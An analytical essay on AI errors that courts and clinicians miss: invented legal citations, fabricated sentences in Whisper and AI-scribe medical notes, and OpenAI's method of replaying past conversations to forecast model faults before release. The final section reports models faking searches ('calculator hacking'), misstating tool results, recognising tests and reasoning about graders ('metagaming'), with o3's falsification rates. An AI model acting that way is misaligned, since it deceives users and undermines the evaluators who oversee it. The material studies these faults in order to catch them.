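Charlotin concludes that hallucinations aren't a major problem and that there aren't many cases, all things considered. He may be right about invented cases, which are the easiest errors to notice, but his database is much weaker evidence about errors that a busy judge would miss.

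### Errors graded by how hard they are to catch

The company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 recorded errors into types, and Hicks lists what can catch several of them. Ordered by the work needed to find them, they look like this:

| Error | Share of recorded errors | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 53% | Look up the citation |
| The quotation is false | 20% | Search the decision for the words |
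| The case is real but misdescribed | 26% | Read the decision carefully |

Looking up a case takes perhaps a minute or two, so even at two minutes each, Feldman could have looked up all 60 of his in two hours. Checking a quotation takes a little longer, because someone has to open the right decision first. A misdescribed case is harder to catch because, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out, it is real and may deal with a related area of law. It will also pass a check by a citator, a service that shows whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision.

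Some errors are in the legal argument rather than the citations. Hicks cites a finding by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, that even the strongest models sometimes concede a point the client didn't need to give up or leave out a strong argument from an earlier filing. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice that something is missing.

The table covers only errors that courts noticed, so errors that are harder to spot probably make up a larger share than it shows. Suppose courts notice half of all invented cases but only a tenth of misdescribed ones. Then for every 53 invented cases and 26 misdescribed ones on record, there would be 106 invented and 260 misdescribed in total, making misdescribed cases the more common error.

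The harder errors seem to be becoming more prominent. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February 2026 decision in which the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit said that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a similar warning from a legal scholar, whose research also found that case numbers fell in the second and third quarters.

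*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false legal claims in the brief. This made the error harder to catch. Searching for the exact words would no longer settle whether the claims were true, so someone would have to read the cases.

### Skipped checks and deceived readers

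In *Mata*, *Flycatcher* and the Illinois case, the filings went out because nobody had properly checked the cited decisions. LoDuca read for style, Feldman relied on software, and the Illinois partners reviewed everything except the cases. A lawyer who never opened a fake decision can't have been fooled by its contents. The record is therefore mostly evidence that people skipped an easy check, and it provides little evidence about whether they could have recognised a bad legal argument.

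LoDuca's affidavit of April 2023 comes closer to a judgement error. By then the excerpts of the fake opinions were attached. He testified that he had seen them and that it "never crossed my mind" they could be bogus. But he also testified that he had relied on Schwartz to find the cases, and nothing in Castel's findings suggests that he studied the excerpts closely.

The rulings that relied on false citations may be better examples of deceived readers, since judges are supposed to examine what lawyers tell them, but that depends on what each judge did. A judge who read a persuasive summary and signed an order without opening the cited cases skipped the same check the lawyers did.

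The partner in Illinois and Schwartz both misunderstood what ChatGPT could do. That probably does more to explain why they relied on its citations than any ability it had to imitate judges. A citation with a court, a year and a page number normally comes from somebody who has seen the case, so readers assume that somebody has checked it. ChatGPT can write such a citation without looking up any case.

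Checking citations is harder for people who represent themselves, who account for 60 per cent of the American cases in LawDistrict's analysis. Many of them can look up a case for free, but they may not have the training to tell whether it supports their argument, and they often use AI because they can't get a lawyer.

When AI subtly misreads a real case, the error looks like ordinary bad lawyering, so it may never enter Charlotin's database. If AI errors often deceive experienced readers, they are probably errors of this kind. Readers can still check the filing against the real decision, whereas some medical recordings no longer exist by the time anyone questions the transcript.

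### Research tools and citation checkers

Many legal research products try to prevent invented citations with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program finds relevant documents and then gives them to the model to use in its answer. Magesh and colleagues found in a 2025 article that leading products of this kind still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. The products and the models behind them have changed since, so those figures shouldn't be used as current error rates.

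More recent evidence is less precise, and none of it gives an independent, up-to-date error rate for the products that law firms buy. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still says that such systems hallucinate, and refers to both the older article and a 2026 appeals court decision, *United States v. Farris*. Harvey's research found that the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that another court has set aside. This finding and the *Nature* report suggest that models now invent fewer sources but still make mistakes with real ones.

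Vendors' assurances about hallucinations are unreliable. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin tracked legal technology companies' marketing claims about hallucinations over time. He found that the main companies had become somewhat more cautious, but most still claimed too much and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

An automatic citation check is more dependable because it compares the brief with real records. Free Law Project's free Citation Lookup tool shows users the case that a citation points to, one citation at a time. Developers can use a related service to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. If Feldman had routinely used either, he would have had a strong warning about most of the 14 cases before he filed.

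Such a check can wrongly flag a real case that is missing from the collection. It can also pass an invented citation if the program confirms only that something exists at the cited page. Feldman's invented Himmelstein citation included "908 F.3d 49", which leads to a page in a real decision about a criminal conviction. The program, or the person using it, also has to compare the name of the case.

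Searching for a case by name can turn up a real result even when the citation is invented. Feldman defended his citation with a screenshot of a Google Scholar search that listed a real case, "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist., LLC", but that case had a different citation, concerned credit reporting, and never mentioned the New York law he was discussing. A search for "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" can now turn up Castel's opinion, because it discusses the fake case by name.

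UNC Law Library describes a recent change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Software can do most of the checking that authorities exist. Hicks says that Citation Lookup doesn't check whether a case supports the point it's cited for, and that this still takes a careful read.

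## Invented sentences in medical transcripts

In many clinics, software now writes the first draft of a patient's record. A speech-recognition model transcribes the consultation, and a language model turns the transcript into a clinical note with headings such as history, examination and plan. A product that does both is called an AI scribe. The doctor edits the note and signs it, which releases it to everyone who treats the patient later. The doctor's review is therefore the last part of the pre-release evaluation, but a doctor who doubts a sentence in the note may have nothing to compare it with.

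### What Whisper added

OpenAI released the speech-recognition model Whisper in September 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of audio from 437 speakers into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each.

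The researchers ran the audio segments through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Whisper tended to invent different text each time, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had said. They then checked these by hand. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about dipping sticks in egg wash.

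Whisper invented text in at least one run for 187 segments, or 1.4 per cent. Across both runs, 312 of 26,280 transcripts (1.2 per cent) contained invented text. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38 per cent of the 312 to be harmful. Violent or sexual content and stereotypes appeared in 19 per cent, made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13 per cent, and "false authority" in 8 per cent. The last group includes "Thank you for watching!", which most readers would probably ignore. The true number is likely to be higher, because the method misses any sentence that Whisper invented identically in both runs.

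Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of segments from speakers with aphasia, against 1.2 per cent for the control group. On average, 41 per cent of an aphasic speaker's segment contained no detectable speech, compared with 15 per cent for the control group, and Koenecke and colleagues suspect that Whisper sometimes turns background noise into words when nobody is speaking. In their statistical model, that difference in silence raises the odds of invented text by about 28 per cent, other things being equal. Pauses are probably only part of the explanation, since within each group the segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest.

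The standard measure of speech recognition, word error rate, is poor at exposing this fault. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Ten invented words about a stabbing count the same as ten misheard ones, although a reader can usually guess that "orchestra violence" means "orchestra violins". A model that sometimes invents sentences can therefore still get an excellent score.

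By December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12 of the 187 segments. Luck can't explain that drop, since the same segments had produced inventions in 312 of 374 earlier runs. But in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a recent version still wrote text for 86.88 per cent of recordings that contained no speech. This is a harder test than a consultation, which is mostly speech. The team reduced the rate to 27.33 per cent by adjusting the model's internal activity.

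### A hospital tool that deleted the audio

OpenAI advised against using Whisper for decisions where errors could have serious consequences, but hospitals used it anyway. In October 2024 the Associated Press published *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). By then, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, which estimated that the tool had been used for about 7 million visits. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

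Some people who used Whisper for other work told the reporters about much higher error rates. A researcher studying public meetings found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts he inspected. The difference is partly due to recording length. If each ten-second segment had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of containing invented text, 57 per cent of ten-minute recordings would contain some. This calculation isn't an estimate for Nabla, which had adapted the model to medical language.

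Nobody could compare Nabla's transcripts with what people had said, because the tool erased the audio. Martin Raison, the company's chief technology officer, said this was for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". Nabla said it knew that Whisper could hallucinate and was addressing the problem. It also said that no model is perfect and that medical staff had to edit and approve the notes, though this requirement could change.

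Keeping the transcript but not the audio would let a reviewer check whether the language model had misread the transcript, but not whether the speech model had invented a sentence. If it had, the note and the transcript would agree, and the false sentence would look well supported.

### Three tests of AI scribes

Later studies examine the finished notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), the 31 doctors in a trial at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024 rated some of their own draft notes. Ontario's procurement agency gave every company that wanted approval the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes their comments on the 20 products that won approval.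 *One note in three*, a preprint by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, none with a real patient. AI models searched the notes for errors, and two of the models then tried to refute each error found.

| Study | Notes examined | Errors | Severity | Errors caught by the signing doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 | Omissions in 18% of notes, invented content in 11.5% | 5.3% of notes had an error that risked serious harm | Not measured separately, since the doctors rated their own drafts |
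| Auditor General of Ontario | Two recordings for each of 20 products | 9 products invented content, 12 recorded the wrong drug, 17 missed mental health details | Not graded | Not tested |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 | At least one error in 31.3% of notes | 476 of 617 graded findings were critical | Not tested |

Some of the errors could have led to bad treatment. One draft at Davis included a false statement that the patient had diabetes, and another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. In the preprint, two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who later relied on that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

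The figure of one note in three depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. Using different standards, Fox and colleagues found errors in 28 to 97 per cent of a sample of the notes. Their main figure falls to 24.8 per cent without invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided. The high share of critical findings isn't representative of scribe errors in general, because the review had already filtered out most minor errors and counted some errors more than once.

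Ontario's approvals were a decision error. Evaluators had noticed the faults in the notes, at least when they knew what the recordings contained, but accuracy counted for only 20 of 530 points and had no minimum score. A product could get zero for accuracy and still reach the pass mark of 371.

The province also relied on doctors to review the notes but did not require them to confirm in the software that they had. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, calls the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as buyers are disciplined and people review the notes.

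### How much the signing doctor catches

There seems to be no good study of how many scribe errors get past the doctor who signs. The doctors at Davis could report only the errors they noticed, and they worked largely from memory. Half of the ratings came more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after. The scribe's supplier had editing data for 960 notes, and doctors had left 14.9 per cent of them unchanged. Leaving a note unchanged doesn't prove carelessness, since the doctors found nothing wrong with 68 per cent of the notes they rated.

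The closest thing to a direct test of whether doctors catch invented text involved a tool that drafts emergency department discharge notes rather than transcripts. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports one invented passage in 50 drafts, about a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the passage, and the least experienced one left it in. One error is too few to estimate a rate, but the case shows that a doctor can sign a false statement about treatment.

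Fox and colleagues mention a scribe company's preprint in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 per cent of the AI notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2 per cent. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged things that didn't matter. Clinicians don't always agree on what counts as an error, and their agreement can be uninformative. When Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians a mixture of confirmed and rejected errors, one called 29 of 30 genuine and the other 16 of 16. Nearly all may have been real, or clinicians may tend to accept what somebody has already flagged.

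*Calm-Whisper* (2025), a paper on reducing these inventions, claims that reviewers can recognise most of those that occur during speech. This is believable for the stranger ones. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. A doctor should also remember whether they examined a patient, but may well not remember whether the patient's pain had lasted two weeks or three. Another doctor who reads the note a year later would have no memory of the visit to check it against.

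Britain's rules now rely on this review by clinicians, which has not been measured. In April 2025 NHS England told health organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices. By August 2026, according to Fox and colleagues, the regulator's position was that a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device.

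A signed note looks the same whether the doctor believed a false sentence or never read it, so these records can't show how well doctors judge AI output. To find out, a hospital would have to keep some recordings and compare them with both the drafts and the signed notes.

### Compared with notes written by people

Doctors also make mistakes when they write notes themselves. A study by a scribe company, which Fox and colleagues summarise, found hallucinations in 31 per cent of AI notes and 20 per cent of notes doctors wrote for the same visits. If those figures are right, the 11-point difference is a better measure of the scribe's effect than the full 31 per cent. In the emergency department study, the drafts left out six items, and doctors writing without the tool omitted the same items 58 per cent of the time.

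People did better than AI scribes in the larger of two recent comparisons. HealthDay (2026) reports that 30 raters assessed notes written by 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five standardised cases. The AI notes scored worse in all ten areas, including accuracy and freedom from hallucination, and The Hospitalist reports that the gaps were wider when the recording had background noise or the speakers wore masks. A smaller trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 pairs of notes. The AI notes scored higher overall, at 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6, but slightly lower for accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83.

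If a clinic deletes the audio after an AI scribe writes a note, the only person left who can check the note against what the patient said may be a busy doctor skimming text they didn't write. Handwritten notes had no recording behind them either, but the person who wrote them had heard the patient.

### When nobody reports harm

Ontario officials have said that there are no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 doctors there who use scribes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, but this is weak reassurance. Suppose each doctor signs 1,000 scribe notes a year, and one in a thousand contains a dangerous false sentence. That makes 5,000 dangerous notes a year. If one in a hundred of those harms a patient, and one in 50 of the harms is traced back to the scribe, 50 patients would be harmed each year but officials would receive only one report on average. In more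 than a third of years, they would receive none. These numbers are invented, but nobody can measure the real ones without the recordings.

The errors that come to light tend to be ones that contradict another record. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes cases that patients reported to Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog. In one, the AI recorded that a patient had demyelination, a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, when a scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning no sign of it. The scan result could prove the note wrong. If an AI scribe invents a statement by the patient, there may be no other record to check it against, and the error may surface only if the patient reads the note or a later treatment goes wrong.

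There are still serious reasons to delete the recordings. People tell doctors things they tell nobody else, and a deleted recording can't leak. Burke and Schellmann spoke to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state lawmaker who refused to let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with technology companies. In Ontario, an unapproved transcription tool recorded patient information at a hospital meeting in September 2024 and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

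A hospital could delete most recordings once the doctor has signed the note and, with patients' consent, keep a random sample for an independent check. If 2.5 per cent of signed notes contained a serious invention, the hospital could estimate that rate to within about one percentage point from a sample of 1,000. The sample wouldn't help a patient whose recording had been deleted and whose treatment went wrong two years later.

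## Replaying past conversations to find faults before release

A hospital that kept a sample of its recordings could count the false sentences in its notes, but only after doctors had signed the notes. OpenAI has tried to make a similar count before release. In June 2026 it published a method it calls deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers messages that people sent to an older one. Researchers count the bad answers and use that count to forecast how often the new model will give them after release.

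Developers can measure the rate of bad answers in real use only after release, so an accurate forecast would give them earlier warning of problems. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared their forecasts with what happened after release, and the results were mixed.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete everything after it.
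2. The unreleased model writes a new reply to that message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers write grading instructions for each fault they want to track, including any new ones, and then freeze them. An AI grader applies the instructions, and the share of replies it flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

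If someone adjusted the grader between the last two steps, the rates could differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and the older model wrote the earlier ones. The method could miss a fault that builds up over many turns, such as flattery that gradually reinforces a delusion. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, so testing only one reply may make little difference for the faults they track.

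The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, programming work in Codex and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result. Plain flattery isn't on the list, although one category covers replies that reinforce delusions.

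### Calculator hacking

The best evidence that replay can reveal a new fault comes from GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The model sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, so a user could easily think it had looked up the answer.

Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and class it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. Sheahan and Carroll write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that the model "learned to invoke search superficially". That would make sense if training rewarded using search, but neither they nor Williams and colleagues name the reward signal. OpenAI was tracking the habit by the time it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so the detection lag was less than four months.

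Williams and colleagues later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1 and found that their audit would have exposed calculator hacking before release. OpenAI's announcement says this too, but elsewhere it says the method "was able to surface" the fault before release, which makes it sound as if the audit actually found the fault at that time.

People who already know about a fault can't easily tell whether they would have taken the first sign of it seriously. OpenAI had counted how often its model mentioned goblins in November 2025 and seen nothing alarming. Calculator hacking was also easy to detect because it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that finding one fairly common fault is limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

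Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March found no new type of misbehaviour, although goblin metaphors were becoming more common that month. The audit looked for misaligned behaviour, and an odd metaphor hardly qualifies. Evaluators who replay conversations still have to decide what counts as a fault. OpenAI could have counted creature words in the replayed answers if someone had thought of it.

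### Predicting rises and falls

The study's most impressive result is how well replay predicted the direction of large changes between one model and the next. For harmful content, Williams and colleagues compared replay with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts from real conversations where earlier models had responded badly. In 13 cases, the real rate of a fault rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

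Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because their test for extremist content found no failures in any model and so couldn't predict a change in either direction. Those ties are a real weakness, but in the other ten cases replay was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times, a difference that could be luck.

Difficult prompts can also mislead because they don't show how often such situations arise. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt about non-violent crime. From that score and earlier models' results, the team forecast 0.7 faults per 100,000 replies. Replaying past conversations gave a forecast of 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

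The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in faults per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
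| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, was a clear success. The last three are worrying because replay predicted substantial falls and the rates rose instead. A company that relied on those forecasts would have been reassured about faults that were becoming more common.

For eight of the 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecasts implied that the rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5. Four of those rates then changed by at least that much in the predicted direction, and a fifth changed in that direction by slightly less. The other three are the failures in the table. Someone deciding whether to release a model would see only the predicted changes, because the real ones are known only after release.

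### Compared with assuming nothing will change

A forecasting method should at least beat the assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one, but replaying past conversations did not clearly beat it for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI reports a median error factor of 1.5 across its forecasts. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. But the no-change assumption also has a median error factor of about 1.5 on the rates published for GPT-5.4. Replay was off by more than a factor of two in five categories, compared with seven for the no-change assumption, but its worst error was much larger.

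Williams and colleagues chose a statistical score for the comparison in advance. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader finds *K* faults in *N* replies, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better. The formula penalises a forecast heavily when a supposedly rare fault turns out to be common. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse.

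To test whether chance could explain the average, the team took the difference between the two methods in each category and recalculated the average for every possible combination of plus and minus signs. In about 66 per cent of the combinations, the average was at least as favourable to replay as in the real data (*p* = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence of an overall gain from replay.

Common faults dominate this score, so it barely reflects performance on rare ones. Calculator hacking alone accounts for most of replay's overall deficit. Without it, replay scores only slightly worse than the no-change assumption.

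Replay was more accurate than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. However, the no-change assumption is necessarily wrong by at least that factor in the first group, and nobody can tell before release which categories will be in it.

The forecasts also went through three versions.

| Version | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
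|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | Better in 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

The team made its replay system more realistic after GPT-5.4 came out and then issued the April forecasts. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes, so they couldn't have tuned the forecasts to fit them. But a company deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March version, which didn't clearly beat either alternative.

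The final version corrects two mistakes. One was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues disclosed the errors although both corrections worsened their method's results. They also don't treat the final comparison with the difficult prompts as confirmation. Their openness makes the study more credible, but outsiders can't repeat the work because OpenAI holds the conversations.

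OpenAI also checked GPT-5.4 with an early version of replay before releasing it. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) concluded that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in bad behaviour. Two of the faults OpenAI had checked for, calculator hacking and misstated tool results, then roughly tripled. The conclusion may still be defensible, because even the more common of the two affected only about one reply in 480.

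The same document implies a harassment rate of about 47 per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would stop some harassing replies, but the rate measured later was 63.4 per 100,000. If both counts used the same definition, the forecast was too low even before adjusting for the safeguards.

### Why the replay missed GPT-5.4's calculator hacking

Williams and colleagues traced the source of their errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the model and the users' messages the same as in real use, so any large difference in results had to come from the replay system. They also compared this run with one based on GPT-5.2's conversations to see how much a change in users' messages mattered.

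The replay system caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with the actual factor of 21 for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main problem was that it generated replies with different software than it uses to serve users. It says it has since fixed this, but it gives no new forecast for calculator hacking.

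Replay is supposed to reduce the mismatch between testing and real use, but here the model answered real messages in conditions that were not quite right. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the audit might well have missed it, because at the forecast rate 200,000 replies would contain only three or four examples.

Conversations in which the model used tools are especially hard to replay. The files and web pages it relied on change from day to day, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had a second AI model make up the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex.

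At first, another model shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6 per cent of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may miss the same flaws, but replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions also gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

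The choice of conversations matters too. Fault rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed system prompts during those periods. Williams and colleagues now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

The graders are another weakness. The same AI model grades the replayed answers and the real ones, so a kind of fault it can't recognise will be missing from both counts, and the forecast will look accurate. For some categories, the grader also depends on the written reasoning of the model being tested. It can tell that the model claimed something it took to be false only if the reasoning shows this, and future models' reasoning may show less.

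### Why a replayed conversation rarely looks like a test

Replay had a much clearer advantage in hiding the test from the model. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all standard tests (see the first section), but it labelled only 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. Williams and colleagues also had AI monitors check the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. The table shows the percentages for each measure.

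| Measure | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the conversation a test when asked | 5.38 | 5.12 | 99.99 | 100 |
| Reasons that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018 | 0.007 | 26.80 | 1.20 |
| Reasons about graders or oversight | 0.12 | 0.076 | 61.87 | 76.03 |

Scheming here means secretly working against what the model's developers or users want. The standard tests were often recognisable as tests from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A replayed conversation has fewer such cues because a real person wrote the messages for their own reasons. In some of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mislabelled, people were informally testing the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

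For these measurements, the team replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations. In an actual forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations and might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own, so the measured result may be somewhat better than a forecast would achieve.

Reasoning about graders matters because a model might behave well only when it expects someone to check. OpenAI calls such reasoning "metagaming" in a March 2026 post, after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose their moves. During one phase of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which its reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. That phase included no alignment tests and came before any safety training, so training on other tasks was enough to produce the increase.

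One experiment suggests that the incentives in a test affect how often a model reasons about being evaluated. In one version, OpenAI told the model that scoring too high would block its deployment, and reasoning about the evaluation became much more common during training. This didn't happen in a second version, where scoring too low would block deployment.

Later training can also make such reasoning harder to find. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between the end of that phase and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about the graders. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which.

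Replay avoids part of this problem by removing the cues, and there may be other ways to remove them. Ivanov says that LURE, his published set of tests for scheming, is indistinguishable from real conversations. If he is right, his method would let testers study situations that seldom arise in ordinary use.

### The rule of three

However realistic the conversations are, a sample can miss a rare fault. A simple rule shows how much a clean result proves. It starts from the first section's formula, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, for the chance that *n* replies contain no example of a fault with rate *p*. To find the highest rate that could plausibly produce a clean result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

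(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

By the rule of three, if *n* trials produce no failures, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent. The limit is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

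Finding no failures in one million replayed conversations rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above three in a million. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations, OpenAI would need to replay 30 million, about 23 times as many as in the whole study. A service that handled a billion conversations a day would produce about a hundred such failures daily.

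OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. It used roughly 200,000 conversations from each of the three older models, so a fault at that rate would appear once on average in each set. The chance of seeing it at least once would be only 63 per cent, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would take 600,000 conversations. If 200,000 conversations contain no example of a fault, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 1.5 per 100,000 on its rate, or one in about 67,000.

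A single example may not be enough for anyone to notice a new kind of fault. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit finds every new fault that appears at least ten times. For a sample of 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new faults, they calculate that the audit can rule out only faults that occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations, or 20 times in the sample on average. The assumption that the audit always notices a fault that appears ten times is untested, apart from the retrospective result for calculator hacking.

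More conversations also mean more false alarms. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000. In 30 million conversations it would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and someone would have to find about three real examples of the once-in-ten-million fault among them. The difficulty with very rare faults is therefore finding examples, whereas with common faults, such as the small drops in Claude's coding scores, it was telling a real change from chance.

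Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. If all the failures occurred in the riskiest 1 per cent of conversations, the fault would appear once in 100,000 of those, and 300,000 of them would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Using this smaller sample depends on knowing which conversations are risky. New abilities may cause failures in situations that nobody has thought to include, or that older conversations don't contain.

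### Letting outsiders replay public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, donated by people in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. Using the WildChat forecasts, the researchers correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50 per cent.

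Sheahan and Carroll describe their results with WildChat as "surprisingly accurate". GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat messages about as often as in real use, although people had written the messages long before the model existed. But to cover 95 per cent of the forecasts, they had to allow for errors of up to a factor of about 11 in either direction. Forecasts with errors that large can distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but they are often too crude for a decision about a release.

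The results were worst for faults involving tools and longer tasks, where the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3 per cent consist only of a greeting.

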